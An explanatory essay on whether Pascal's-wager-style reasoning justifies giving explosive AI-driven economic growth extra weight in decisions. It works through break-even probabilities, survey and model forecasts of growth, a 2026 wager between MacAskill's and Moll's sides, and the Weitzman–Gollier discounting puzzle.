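# Pascal's-Wager-Style Arguments for Giving High-Growth Scenarios Extra Weight

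## What is the argument for giving high-growth scenarios extra weight?

Economic output today usually grows by 2 to 3 percent a year. In a high-growth scenario, it grows far faster. The extreme case is explosive growth, which most writers define as at least 30 percent a year, about ten times today's rate. Some philosophers and writers on artificial intelligence hold that high-growth scenarios should count for more in today's decisions than their probability suggests, even if they are unlikely. They argue that if fast growth does come, far more will depend on what people did beforehand.

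The reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that one should bet on God's existence however doubtful it seems. The growth argument keeps most of the wager's structure, but its prize is finite, which is a large difference.

### Pascal's wager

The French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal set out his wager in the unfinished notes that became his *Pensées*. He argued that believing in God is the better bet, without trying to prove that God exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* describes several arguments in the notes, the simplest of which needs no probabilities. If God exists, believers gain everything, and if God does not exist, believers and unbelievers end up equally well off. Betting on God can therefore turn out better than betting against, but never worse.

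Pascal anticipated the obvious objection that one may be staking too much. A religious life requires sacrifices, and if there is no God, the believer makes them for nothing. When one choice is better than another in some states of the world but worse in others, comparing the choices requires the probabilities of those states.

The usual tool for this is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The encyclopedia's example is a coin game that costs $1 to play and pays $3 on heads and nothing on tails. The player ends up $2 ahead or $1 behind, so the expected value is ½ × $2 − ½ × $1, or 50 cents, and playing is better than declining. If the prize drops to $2, the expected value is zero, and playing is no better or worse than declining. Expected utility is calculated the same way, but with utilities, which are numbers for how much a person values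 each outcome. It can differ from expected monetary value because an extra dollar usually matters less to someone who is already rich.

Pascal's main argument includes an infinite utility in this sum. In the table below, *p* is the probability that God exists, and *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ are any finite numbers.

| | God exists (*p*) | God does not exist (1 − *p*) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
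| Bet on God | ∞ | *f*₁ | ∞ |
| Bet against God | *f*₂ | *f*₃ | finite |

Any positive probability *p* multiplied by infinity is infinity, whether *p* is one half or one in a billion. This is why the wager seems to apply to everyone who isn't completely certain that there is no God.

The same property prevents the rule from favoring a direct bet on God over a much less likely one. Hájek and Jackson's *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* describes someone who enters a lottery with a million tickets and resolves to bet on God only if ticket number one wins. That plan also has infinite expected utility, so the rule ranks it equal to betting on God outright. The standard axioms of expected utility theory also exclude infinite values. One of them, continuity, holds that if someone prefers B to A and C to B, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If A is $0, B is $1 and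 C is salvation, every gamble with any chance of salvation is better than $1, so no gamble is exactly as good.

A finite version avoids both problems. Hájek and Jackson note that it can still persuade everyone Pascal is addressing, because they are finite in number. One of them assigns the lowest positive probability to God's existence, and a finite prize big enough to persuade that person will persuade the rest. But once the size of the prize is fixed, the probability matters again. The same is true of growth arguments, which don't need to assume that a richer economy is infinitely good. Anyone who makes one therefore needs to estimate the probability, the gain and what would have to be given up.

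The infinite form of the wager appears in some writing about AI. In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020), Leben treats the destruction of humanity by AI as a perhaps infinite loss, which would seem to rule out building it. He then adds a second infinite loss, the extinction of a humanity that only AI could have saved. He thinks the two losses cancel, so AI's ordinary benefits favour building it. I think that last step fails because, in the wager's own arithmetic, adding a finite benefit to an infinity changes nothing. If the losses were finite, they would cancel only if probability times size were equal for both.

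### The arithmetic of growth

Growth compounds, so modest differences in the yearly rate lead to very large differences in the size of an economy within a working life. An economy that grows at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 10 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 percent | 7.3 years | 2.6 times | 17 times |
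| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 14 times | about 2,600 times |

At 2 percent annual growth, the economy would be roughly twice its current size by the time today's thirty-year-olds retire. At 30 percent, it would double about every two and a half years. Growth that fast gives the argument much of its appeal, but these figures measure only the size of the economy, and today's choices do not necessarily matter more in a bigger economy.

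### The argument and its break-even point

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Fast growth has some real probability.
2. Much more depends on our choice if fast growth comes than if growth stays ordinary.
3. We should rank our options by expected value.
4. So the fast-growth scenario should count for more in the choice than its probability.

Suppose the choice is whether to prepare for fast growth. Let *C* be what preparing costs, on balance, if growth stays ordinary, and *G* what it gains, on balance, if growth is fast. With a probability *p* of fast growth, preparing beats not preparing by

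*pG* − (1 − *p*)*C*

in expected value. Setting this to zero gives the break-even probability:

*p*\* = *C* / (*G* + *C*)

Preparing is the better option when the probability of high growth is above *p*\*. In the coin game with the $2 prize, *C* and *G* are both $1, so *p*\* is one half, exactly the chance of heads. If *C* is 1 and *G* is 50, *p*\* is 1/51, or about 2 percent. Someone who is 97 percent sure that growth will stay ordinary would then still do better, in expectation, by preparing.

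The extra weight in the conclusion also has a size. Take the two parts of the sum, *pG* and (1 − *p*)*C*, and ask what share of their total comes from the fast-growth part. The extra weight is the amount by which that share exceeds *p*. For *C* = 1 and *G* = 50:

| Probability of fast growth | Expected gain if fast | Expected cost if ordinary | Net | Fast growth's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.50 | 0.99 | −0.49 | 34 percent |
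| 1/51 (about 2 percent) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 50 percent |
| 5 percent | 2.50 | 0.95 | +1.55 | 72 percent |
| 20 percent | 10.00 | 0.80 | +9.20 | 93 percent |

Fast growth can get extra weight and still not decide the choice. In the top row, its share is 34 times its probability, but preparing is still a mistake. Fast growth gets extra weight whenever *G* is larger than *C*. If the two are equal, its share is *p*.

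The argument relies most on its premise about what depends on our choice. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives one reason to accept that premise. It argues that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and that during those years people would face consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, for example about new weapons of mass destruction or AI-enabled autocracies. If so, preparing now could be very valuable, because there would be little time to prepare later.

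Vinding, in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, doubts that fast scenarios have higher stakes. He points out that one set of values could also become permanently locked in under slow growth, and that efforts to steer a slower world may be more likely to succeed and less likely to do accidental harm. He argues only that people shouldn't assume fast scenarios deserve priority, and doesn't claim that slow ones do. In the formula, a large *G* needs evidence beyond a high growth rate.

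Critics also contest the premise about expected value. They object that it leads to fanaticism, the view that any tiny probability of a good enough outcome beats a guaranteed modest good. They illustrate this with Pascal's mugging, a story in which a thief promises an astronomical reward in exchange for a wallet.

### Belief, weight and certainty

The premises imply that fast growth should get more weight because of its stakes. This is easy to confuse with thinking fast growth more likely or acting as if it were certain, neither of which follows from the premises.

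A real bet helps distinguish how likely people think a scenario is from how much weight they give it. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Measuring from the previous peak excludes rebounds from recessions. Here *C* is $60,000 and *G* is $240,000, so the break-even probability *p*\* is 20 percent. If a dollar is worth a little less to people in a boom, the break-even probability in terms of utility is somewhat higher.

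Someone who puts the chance of such growth at 10 percent would lose money on average by joining MacAskill's side of the bet, with an expected loss of $30,000 on a full $60,000 stake. Yet the same person should prepare for the growth if preparing takes 1 unit of resources and returns 50 if the growth happens, since that choice breaks even at a probability of 2 percent. The two choices are consistent because they use the same probability but have different payoffs.

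Treating the weight as a probability leads to worse choices. Suppose there is also an all-in plan, such as a household ending its retirement saving and spending everything on preparation. The plan gains 60 if growth is fast and loses 20 if it is not. At a 5 percent probability of fast growth, its expected value is −16, against +1.55 for ordinary preparation. It beats ordinary preparation only if fast growth is more than about 66 percent likely. But fast growth's share of the decision at 5 percent was 72 percent, so someone who mistook that share for a probability would choose the all-in plan. They would be counting the stakes twice, first in calculating the 72 percent and again in using it to compare the plans.

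Acting as if fast growth were certain leads to the same mistake, since a person who was certain would also choose 60 over 50. This would be harmless in Pascal's infinite version, where the best choice is the same for any positive probability as it is for certainty. In a finite wager, the best choice can depend on how probable fast growth is.

Hájek and Jackson distinguish two versions of Pascal's wager. The doxastic wager involves coming to believe in God, while the acceptance wager involves acting as if God exists or making a religious commitment. The growth argument compares the options in each decision, using whatever probability of high growth the evidence supports, so it requires neither a new belief nor a blanket commitment.

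### What a choice can change

How much difference a choice makes within a scenario is separate from how good that scenario would be. Suppose the world is worth 1,000,000 under fast growth and 100 under ordinary growth, and a training programme would add 1 under ordinary growth and nothing under fast growth, because machines would do the work anyway. Nearly all the expected value then comes from the fast-growth scenario whether or not the programme runs, but the programme makes a difference only under ordinary growth. *G* is therefore zero for this choice, and fast growth should get no extra weight.

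The essay *assumptions about the far future and cause priority* describes an imaginary planner who expects the economy to eventually reach a plateau, with most of the future lying beyond it. Speeding up growth would bring the plateau a little closer but change almost nothing afterwards, so it would add little to the future's total value. The enormous size of the future he pictures therefore doesn't strengthen the case for growth, and he favours reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe instead.

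The probability of a scenario also differs from the probability that one person's act changes how it turns out. *G* can obscure this difference because it is often an average itself. Suppose preparing costs 1 whatever happens, and under fast growth it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of securing a benefit worth 5.1 million. The average benefit is 51, and subtracting the cost gives *G* = 50, so the formula gives the same break-even point as it would for a guaranteed gain of 50. But if fast growth has a 5 percent probability, preparing has only a 1 in 2 million chance of securing the benefit, and someone who would accept a 5 percent chance of success may reject that one.

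In a passage quoted in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest 1 in 100,000 as a lower bound on a plausible probability that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert an existential catastrophe from AI. If the effect scales with the money, a gift of $10,000 has about a 1 in 10 billion chance of doing so. The Thing of Things blog post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* discusses an even smaller figure, a 1 in 1 sextillion chance of improving the future, and objects that people reason very badly about such numbers. That objection applies to the effect of a single act. It doesn't show that the scenario itself is improbable, and a society acting together may have a far better chance of changing the result than any of its members.

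### Who makes the argument

Stuart (2025) gives the most direct popular version of the argument in *The Philosophical Bet We All Need to Make in the Age of AI*, an essay for Time. He writes that AI either will or will not transform work, education and society within a short time. If people prepare and nothing happens, they will have spent money on digital literacy, rethought some rigid institutions and perhaps run unnecessary basic-income pilots. If they don't prepare and the change comes quickly, they risk mass unemployment and widespread social disruption. He concludes that we must bet on transformation.

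Stuart describes an upheaval in work but gives no growth rate and no figures for the probability, the cost or the gain. He also switches between two of Pascal's arguments. He says that much of the preparation would be worthwhile even in a stable world, and that schools need reform regardless. Where that is true, *C* is zero or less, and preparing is the better choice whatever the probability of transformation. This is Pascal's simplest argument, which doesn't use probabilities and doesn't require giving fast change extra weight. The wager proper applies only to measures that would be wasted in an ordinary future, such as liability rules for machines that never arrive, and to justify those he would need numbers. His conclusion is also too strong, because his reasoning supports some preparation but not betting that the transformation will happen.

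In effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, a "wager" is a reason to act on a hypothesis because one's efforts would achieve more if it were true, even when a rival hypothesis is more probable. Vinding discusses a wager on concentrated growth, in which influence over a single AI system that later gains power might achieve far more than influence spread across countless systems. He answers that one would have to pick the right system in advance, which is easy to get wrong, and that laws and shared values might offer similar leverage if growth is widely spread. Both replies reduce the advantage of betting on concentrated growth but leave its probability unchanged.

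*Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (Chappell 2025) gives the argument in its most general form, applied to humanity's long-term future, of which growth is only a part. Chappell argues that even a model that deserves 99 percent confidence and implies low stakes should not reassure us, because a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. He allows an exception when an opposite scenario cancels the first, as in the many-gods objection to Pascal. Whether a 1 percent chance justifies acting depends on the sizes of the possible gain and loss. The gain must be more than 99 times the loss. If it is only 50 times the loss, the break-even chance is about 2 percent.

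David Thorstad, the philosopher who writes Reflective Altruism, calls this move the "nontrivial probability gambit". He objects that its users assign a probability such as 1 percent to a strong claim without offering new evidence for it. Detailed claims about the far future compete with one another, so most of them must have very low probabilities, and he thinks it isn't obvious that the ones he criticises deserve 1 percent rather than a number many orders of magnitude smaller. Fast growth within a decade is a simpler claim, and it can be checked against official statistics. Three people have bet money on a version of it at odds where they would expect to profit only if its probability is above 20 percent. The people who took the other side may put the probability anywhere from just under 20 percent to almost zero.

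## How likely do forecasters think very fast growth is?

If fast growth has a probability of 10 or 20 percent, preparing for it would be like buying ordinary insurance. Critics object to Pascal's wager because it recommends the same bet however improbable the prize, and that objection would be much weaker at those odds than at one in a billion, where it would apply in full. Published forecasts differ widely, partly because some are about how capable AI will become and others are about how fast the economy will grow. The growth forecasts also use different thresholds and dates, and some require growth to stay high for five years while others require only one fast year.

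### The 30 percent threshold

Much of the current debate goes back to a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Vox's *How AI could explode the economy* describes the report's first argument, which is historical. David Roodman, also writing for Open Philanthropy, had studied the world economy back to 10,000 BCE and concluded that the growth rate had risen over time. Another increase would continue that pattern, though Roodman warned readers not to rely on the result too heavily.

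Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) added an economic mechanism. If AI can do human work, companies can enlarge the workforce by building computers, then use part of the added output to pay for more computers. They considered nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and judged that these do not decisively rule out growth about ten times faster than today's. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* notes that both they and Davidson use the 30 percent threshold.

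Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50 percent if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. A reader who thinks such AI has a 40 percent chance of arriving in time, and who expects no explosive growth without it, should put the overall odds at about 20 percent.

History gives some support to both sides. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk, Besiroglu pointed out that farming and industry each greatly accelerated growth, and that countries catching up with richer ones have achieved double-digit growth many times. But those countries could adopt technology that already existed elsewhere. According to Vox, no country has ever sustained growth of 20 to 30 percent a year.

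### What economists and AI experts expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in companies or policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasting) and 401 members of the general public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year from 2025 to 2029, which is barely above the 2.4 percent average of the previous five years but more than most official forecasters expect.

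Respondents also assigned probabilities to three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the "rapid" scenario, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent probability on average, and the median economist gave it 10 percent.

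They then forecast growth again, assuming that the rapid scenario had come about. The table shows each group's median forecasts, in percent per year.

| | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
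| General public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

Growth of about 4 percent would be high for the United States, though the country averaged that rate from 1951 to 1973. The AI experts' median growth forecast is about a sixth of the explosive-growth threshold, even for a world in which machines have outperformed people at most tasks for at least fifteen years.

Only 147 of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, but reweighting their answers to correct for this changed the growth forecasts only slightly or moderately. The answers from the 52 AI experts are unweighted, so they reflect the views of those respondents better than the views of the field.

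### From rapid AI to explosive growth

It is tempting to take the 14 percent as the probability of explosive growth, but the scenario describes what AI can do, and respondents knew that regulation or slow adoption might keep it from being used. To get a probability of fast growth, one has to add up two routes:

*P*(fast growth) = *P*(rapid AI) × *P*(fast growth, given rapid AI) + *P*(no rapid AI) × *P*(fast growth, given no rapid AI)

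The survey allows a rough version of this sum for growth above 10 percent a year. Karger and colleagues combined the individual forecasts into one distribution per group. In the economists' distribution for 2045–49, the chance of such growth appears to be about 5 percent if AI progress is rapid. Multiplying by 14 percent gives 0.7 percent. The second route adds little, and the economists' overall figure appears to be about 0.9 percent. Across all four groups, the overall figures for the late 2040s seem to range from 0.4 to 1.4 percent, with the AI experts highest. For 2025–29 they are close to zero.

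Nobody asked respondents about 30 percent growth, so the survey can't supply a probability for it. Respondents gave only three numbers for each forecast: a median, a 10th percentile and a 90th percentile. Karger and colleagues then fitted a normal curve to each person's numbers. For the late 2040s under rapid AI, a typical economist's forecast has a median of 3.5 percent and a 90th percentile of 7 percent. A normal curve through those two points gives 30 percent growth a probability of less than one in a billion trillion. That probability resembles those in Pascal's mugging, but it comes from the curve's thin tails rather than the economist's own estimate.

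In their written explanations, economists most often said that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly, pointing to electricity, cars and personal computers, each of which took decades to show up in productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account of the same survey, reports that some respondents doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

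Most of the disagreement about long-run growth came from different views of how much highly capable AI would do for the economy, and less came from different views of how likely such AI is. So news of better AI systems may lead forecasters to think rapid AI progress is more likely without bringing their growth forecasts much closer together.

### Forecasts from economic models

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen estimates, published between March 2023 and September 2025, of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve are below 3 percentage points, and the lowest, from the economist Daron Acemoglu, is 0.07. The other two are 18 points and 30 points, the higher one from a model by the research group Epoch AI. Both high estimates come from models in which AI eventually takes over nearly all work, while the low ones mostly assume that it helps with a limited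 set of tasks.

A model's output is also different from its author's forecast. Ege Erdil, the lead author of the 30-point model, told readers that he doesn't expect 30 percent average US growth over the next ten years. He said the model produces that result with some reasonable settings, but his own timeline is longer and the model may be wrong.

*AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, gives the best-known reason for expecting a delay before AI speeds up growth. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will raise the growth rate, which has stayed near 2 percent in the US for 150 years. But production is a chain of tasks, and the weakest links limit total output. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but people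 are not 100 million times more productive. The working-paper version, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), adds that people still have to decide which calculation to run and which hypothesis to test. Growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

Suppose labour is the only input and tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. (The elasticity measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and values below 1 mean that each task is a bottleneck for the rest.) Now suppose machines do a share *s* of the work for free and in unlimited amounts. Output rises to 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level if the displaced workers stay idle, and to 1/(1 − *s*)² times if they all move to the remaining tasks.

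| Share of work automated | Output if freed workers stay idle | Output if freed workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 50 percent | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 100 times |

Infinite productivity in a small part of the economy adds almost nothing to total output. Automating half of all work raises output at most fourfold, or about 15 percent a year if it happens within ten years and under 5 percent a year if it takes thirty. Very fast growth therefore remains possible despite weak links, but only if automation is broad and happens quickly.

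In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Jones and Tonetti built a fuller model of this kind and calibrated it to US history. According to Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), their results include output only 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become visible some time after 2100. Jones and Tonetti's paper is a preliminary draft, and its numbers depend heavily on how fast automation spreads. In its fastest scenario, where every task improves as quickly as computer chips have, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows.

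Epoch AI's model also has bottlenecks. Its default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6, slightly above the 0.5 in the table, but automation proceeds much faster in it. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI does 30 percent of economically useful tasks, but it passes 30 percent only when AI does somewhere between 50 and 70 percent of them.

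### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI capabilities are exploding but still consider annual growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, which would make people about twice as rich in 15 years, compared with ten times as rich at 16.6 percent. They think many people who predict double-digit rates would choose lower ones if they first asked how much richer they expect everyone to be.

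Moll and Imas agree that explosive growth is possible in theory, and that an ordinary textbook model will produce it with innocent-looking settings. Automation replaces labour with capital, so a shortage of workers no longer holds growth back. They argue that five assumptions must all hold for this to happen in practice:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce. If spending shifts to goods that still need human contact, messy manual work or scarce materials, those goods set the pace.
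3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research and development, and technology advances explosively as a result.

A list like this can make a conclusion look less likely than it is, because the assumptions are related. AI good enough to automate the whole economy would probably automate research as well, so the fifth assumption is much more likely if the first is true. Multiplying five separate guesses ignores this and understates the joint probability. With an 80 percent chance for each assumption, the result is 33 percent, and with 50 percent for each, it is 3 percent. Moll and Imas give no probabilities for the individual assumptions and say that they aren't making a forecast.

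It's also not clear that all five assumptions are necessary. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which US growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030. Nearly all of the acceleration comes from automating cognitive work, while faster research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity. AI research might still have to speed up a great deal for machines to become that capable by 2030, so the fifth assumption could matter indirectly. But one or two years of double-digit growth would not require explosive progress in technology generally.

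### Anthropic's scenarios

That extreme scenario is one of three. In the modest scenario, US output in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would have been without AI. It is 8.3 percent higher in the substantial scenario and 32 percent higher in the extreme one, where AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work. Korinek and colleagues write that the scenarios are not predictions and that "we attach no probabilities to them", so the 15 percent figure isn't evidence that such growth is likely.

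The authors also have ties to a company that would profit from an AI boom. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, published the paper. Anton Korinek is Anthropic's head of transformative AI economic studies, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* attributes the model to the company's economics team and lists all five authors as its developers. One of them, Charles Jones, is also the main proponent of the weak-links account, so not all of the authors expect an explosion. Outside economists, including Benjamin Moll, commented on a draft. Some thought the extreme case was better described as a thought experiment, while others thought the model might understate how much AI could accelerate technology.

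Anthropic also surveyed 10,980 Americans about what they expect from AI, and about 10 percent had views in line with the extreme scenario. This doesn't mean that the public gives the scenario a 10 percent chance, because the other 90 percent might consider it quite possible or absurd.

Whether a scenario counts as very fast growth depends partly on how growth is measured. A chart in Brown's *How AI might reshape the economy* (2026) shows US output in the extreme scenario rising from about $31.0 trillion in January 2026 to $44.4 trillion in January 2030. Growth averages 9.4 percent a year over that period because most of the acceleration comes at the end. The survey by Karger and colleagues uses five-year averages, and by that measure even this scenario would not count as growth above 10 percent.

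People have since begun to quote the $44 trillion figure on its own. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* reports Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark telling a meeting of the IMF and the World Bank that an internal model "suggests" the US economy could reach that size by 2030 if AI spreads through it quickly. Clark stated that condition, but people repeating the figure could easily leave it out.

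### The bet

The August 2026 bet between MacAskill's side and Moll's is the closest thing to a probability backed with money. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sets out three separate bets, each at odds of 4 to 1. MacAskill has staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen have each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho, who could lose $200,000 in total.

MacAskill's side wins if US output per person rises by at least 15 percent in one year by the end of 2033. That is half the usual threshold for explosive growth. Only humans count as persons, even if official statistics some day include AI systems in the population. Anthropic's extreme scenario would come close to the 15 percent threshold. If total output grew by 15 percent and the population by half a percent, output per person would grow by about 14.4 percent, and MacAskill's side would narrowly lose.

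Odds of 4 to 1 imply a probability of 20 percent only if a dollar is worth as much after a boom as without one. Suppose instead that utility rises with the logarithm of income, so that a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. Suppose also that incomes in the fast-growth world are half again as high as they would otherwise be. For a stake that is small compared with the bettor's income, winning $4 in that world is worth as much as winning 4/1.5, or $2.67, in the ordinary one. The fast-growth side then breaks even when

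2.67 × *p* = 1 × (1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 1/3.67, or about 27 percent. So on these assumptions, someone who thought fast growth 23 percent likely would expect to gain money from joining MacAskill's side but lose utility.

The correction also applies to Moll and Ho, who would be richer in the world where they lose. They could think fast growth 25 percent likely and still find the bet worthwhile. The size of the correction depends on how each bettor's own income changes. If that income doubles, the break-even probability is 33 percent. But in Anthropic's extreme scenario, wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI. For someone who lives on such a wage, a bet on fast growth is partly insurance against a boom, and the break-even probability falls to about 18 percent.

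None of this fits MacAskill very well, because his winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety, AI governance or the reduction of existential risk, whereas Albanie and Cohen would receive cash. MacAskill's own income after a boom therefore doesn't matter. He would need to compare what $40,000 could do for such a charity after the boom had begun with what he could otherwise do with $10,000. The money might matter less by then if newly rich donors were already funding the field, or more if the most important decisions were still to come.

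### Whether the comparison with Pascal holds

People who expect fast growth often reply that giving it extra weight isn't a Pascal's wager, because its probability is substantial. Whether this is true depends on which claim about growth they mean.

| Claim | Probability | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 14 percent on average | Economists in Karger and colleagues |
| One year of 15 percent growth per person by the end of 2033 | Above or below 20 percent, or about 27 percent with the income correction | The two sides of the bet |
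| Average growth above 10 percent in 2025–29 | Close to zero | All groups in Karger and colleagues |
| Average growth above 10 percent in 2045–49 | About 0.4 to 1.4 percent | All groups in Karger and colleagues |
| 30 percent growth by 2100, given AI that can broadly replace labour | Roughly 50 percent | Erdil and Besiroglu |

The reply is strongest for long horizons. Even someone who gave labour-replacing AI only a 10 percent chance this century would get a 5 percent probability of explosive growth from Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate, and people often act on probabilities of that size.

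It also holds, though less clearly, for growth above 10 percent in the late 2040s. A 1 percent probability requires a potential gain 99 times the potential loss, which is a high ratio but not an astronomical one, and households routinely insure against less likely events.

Forecasters disagree about how likely a single very fast year is by 2033. The fast-growth bettors' probability of 20 percent is plainly too high to be Pascalian. Moll and Imas call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely over a longer period, but don't give a number. An outsider who gave the bettors' figure only a one in ten chance of being right, and otherwise ruled out fast growth, would still arrive at 2 percent. To reach one in a million, the outsider would have to be almost certain that the bettors are wrong.

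The reply has the least support when applied to growth of 30 percent a year by 2030 or soon after. Some people in the AI industry talk about such rates. Moll and Imas quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in *Situational Awareness* that the coming decade "could see" growth of 30 percent or more, and an Anthropic researcher who advises people to plan for the economy doubling in the 2030s. Neither statement includes a probability. No group in the survey forecast anything close to 30 percent, even assuming rapid AI progress. Anyone who cites economists' 14 percent probability to defend preparing for explosive growth by 2030 is using a figure they gave for a different event.

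## Can a small chance of fast growth dominate an average?

Suppose income per person has a 95 percent chance of growing by 2 percent a year for the next 30 years, and a 5 percent chance of growing by 20 percent a year. In the ordinary case, people end up with 1.8 times today's income. In the fast case, they end up with 237 times today's income. Expected income, as a multiple of today's, is

0.95 × 1.81 + 0.05 × 237.4 = 1.72 + 11.87 = 13.6

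The fast case accounts for 11.87 of the 13.6, or 87 percent, even though the ordinary case is 19 times as likely. If planners should base their decisions on expected income, they should spend most of their effort on a scenario they consider unlikely.

A 5 percent chance is high compared with the surveyed forecasts, which put the chance of growth above 10 percent over only five years at roughly 1 percent. But at 1 percent, the fast case would still account for 57 percent of expected income, and at about 0.8 percent it would account for half.

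The horizon matters more, because the two growth rates compound.

| Years | Income if growth is ordinary | Income if growth is fast | Fast case's share of expected income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 times | 6.2 times | 21 percent |
| 20 | 1.5 times | 38 times | 58 percent |
| 30 | 1.8 times | 237 times | 87 percent |
| 50 | 2.7 times | 9,100 times | 99.4 percent |

The fast case also dominates the average only if the boom lasts. If growth ran at 20 percent for five years and then fell back to 2 percent, the fast case would supply only 11 percent of expected income after 30 years. If each year separately had a 5 percent chance of 20 percent growth, good and ordinary years would mostly average out, and expected income would be 2.4 times today's instead of 13.6. The 87 percent figure therefore depends on assuming that the world either stays on a fast path for decades or never enters one.

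### The Weitzman–Gollier puzzle

Economists faced a version of this problem when they tried to value the distant benefits of climate policy. They convert future sums to today's value with a discount rate, which is the percentage they take off for each year of delay. They usually base this rate on what capital earns, and nobody knows what capital will earn over the next two centuries.

Suppose, in the 30-year example, that capital earns 2 percent a year in the ordinary case and 20 percent in the fast case. An investment of $1,000 today will grow to $1,811 in the ordinary case and about $237,400 in the fast one, and the fast case supplies 87 percent of the expected total, as before. A promise of $1,000 in 30 years is worth $552 today in the ordinary case but only $4.21 in the fast one, since those are the amounts that would grow to $1,000 by then. The expected present value is about $525, and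 the fast case supplies 21 cents of it, or 0.04 percent. With the same probabilities and returns, the fast case therefore dominates the expected future value of money invested today but contributes almost nothing to the expected present value of money promised later.

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, argued for averaging present values. As Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, put it, the thing to average across scenarios is the discount factor, meaning today's value of a future dollar, and not the discount rate. If *r* is the uncertain return, *t* the number of years and E the expected value, the rate to use is

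*R* = −(1/*t*) ln E[*e*^(−*rt*)]

This rate falls as the horizon lengthens, towards the lowest rate that has any chance of being right. Compounding shrinks a distant dollar so much in the high-return scenarios that eventually only the low-return scenario contributes to the average. Weitzman concluded that long-term policy should lean towards what would be best if returns turned out low, because that scenario counts for more in the expected net benefit. This is an argument for extra weight in the sense used here, but it favours the low-return scenario, which usually means slow growth.

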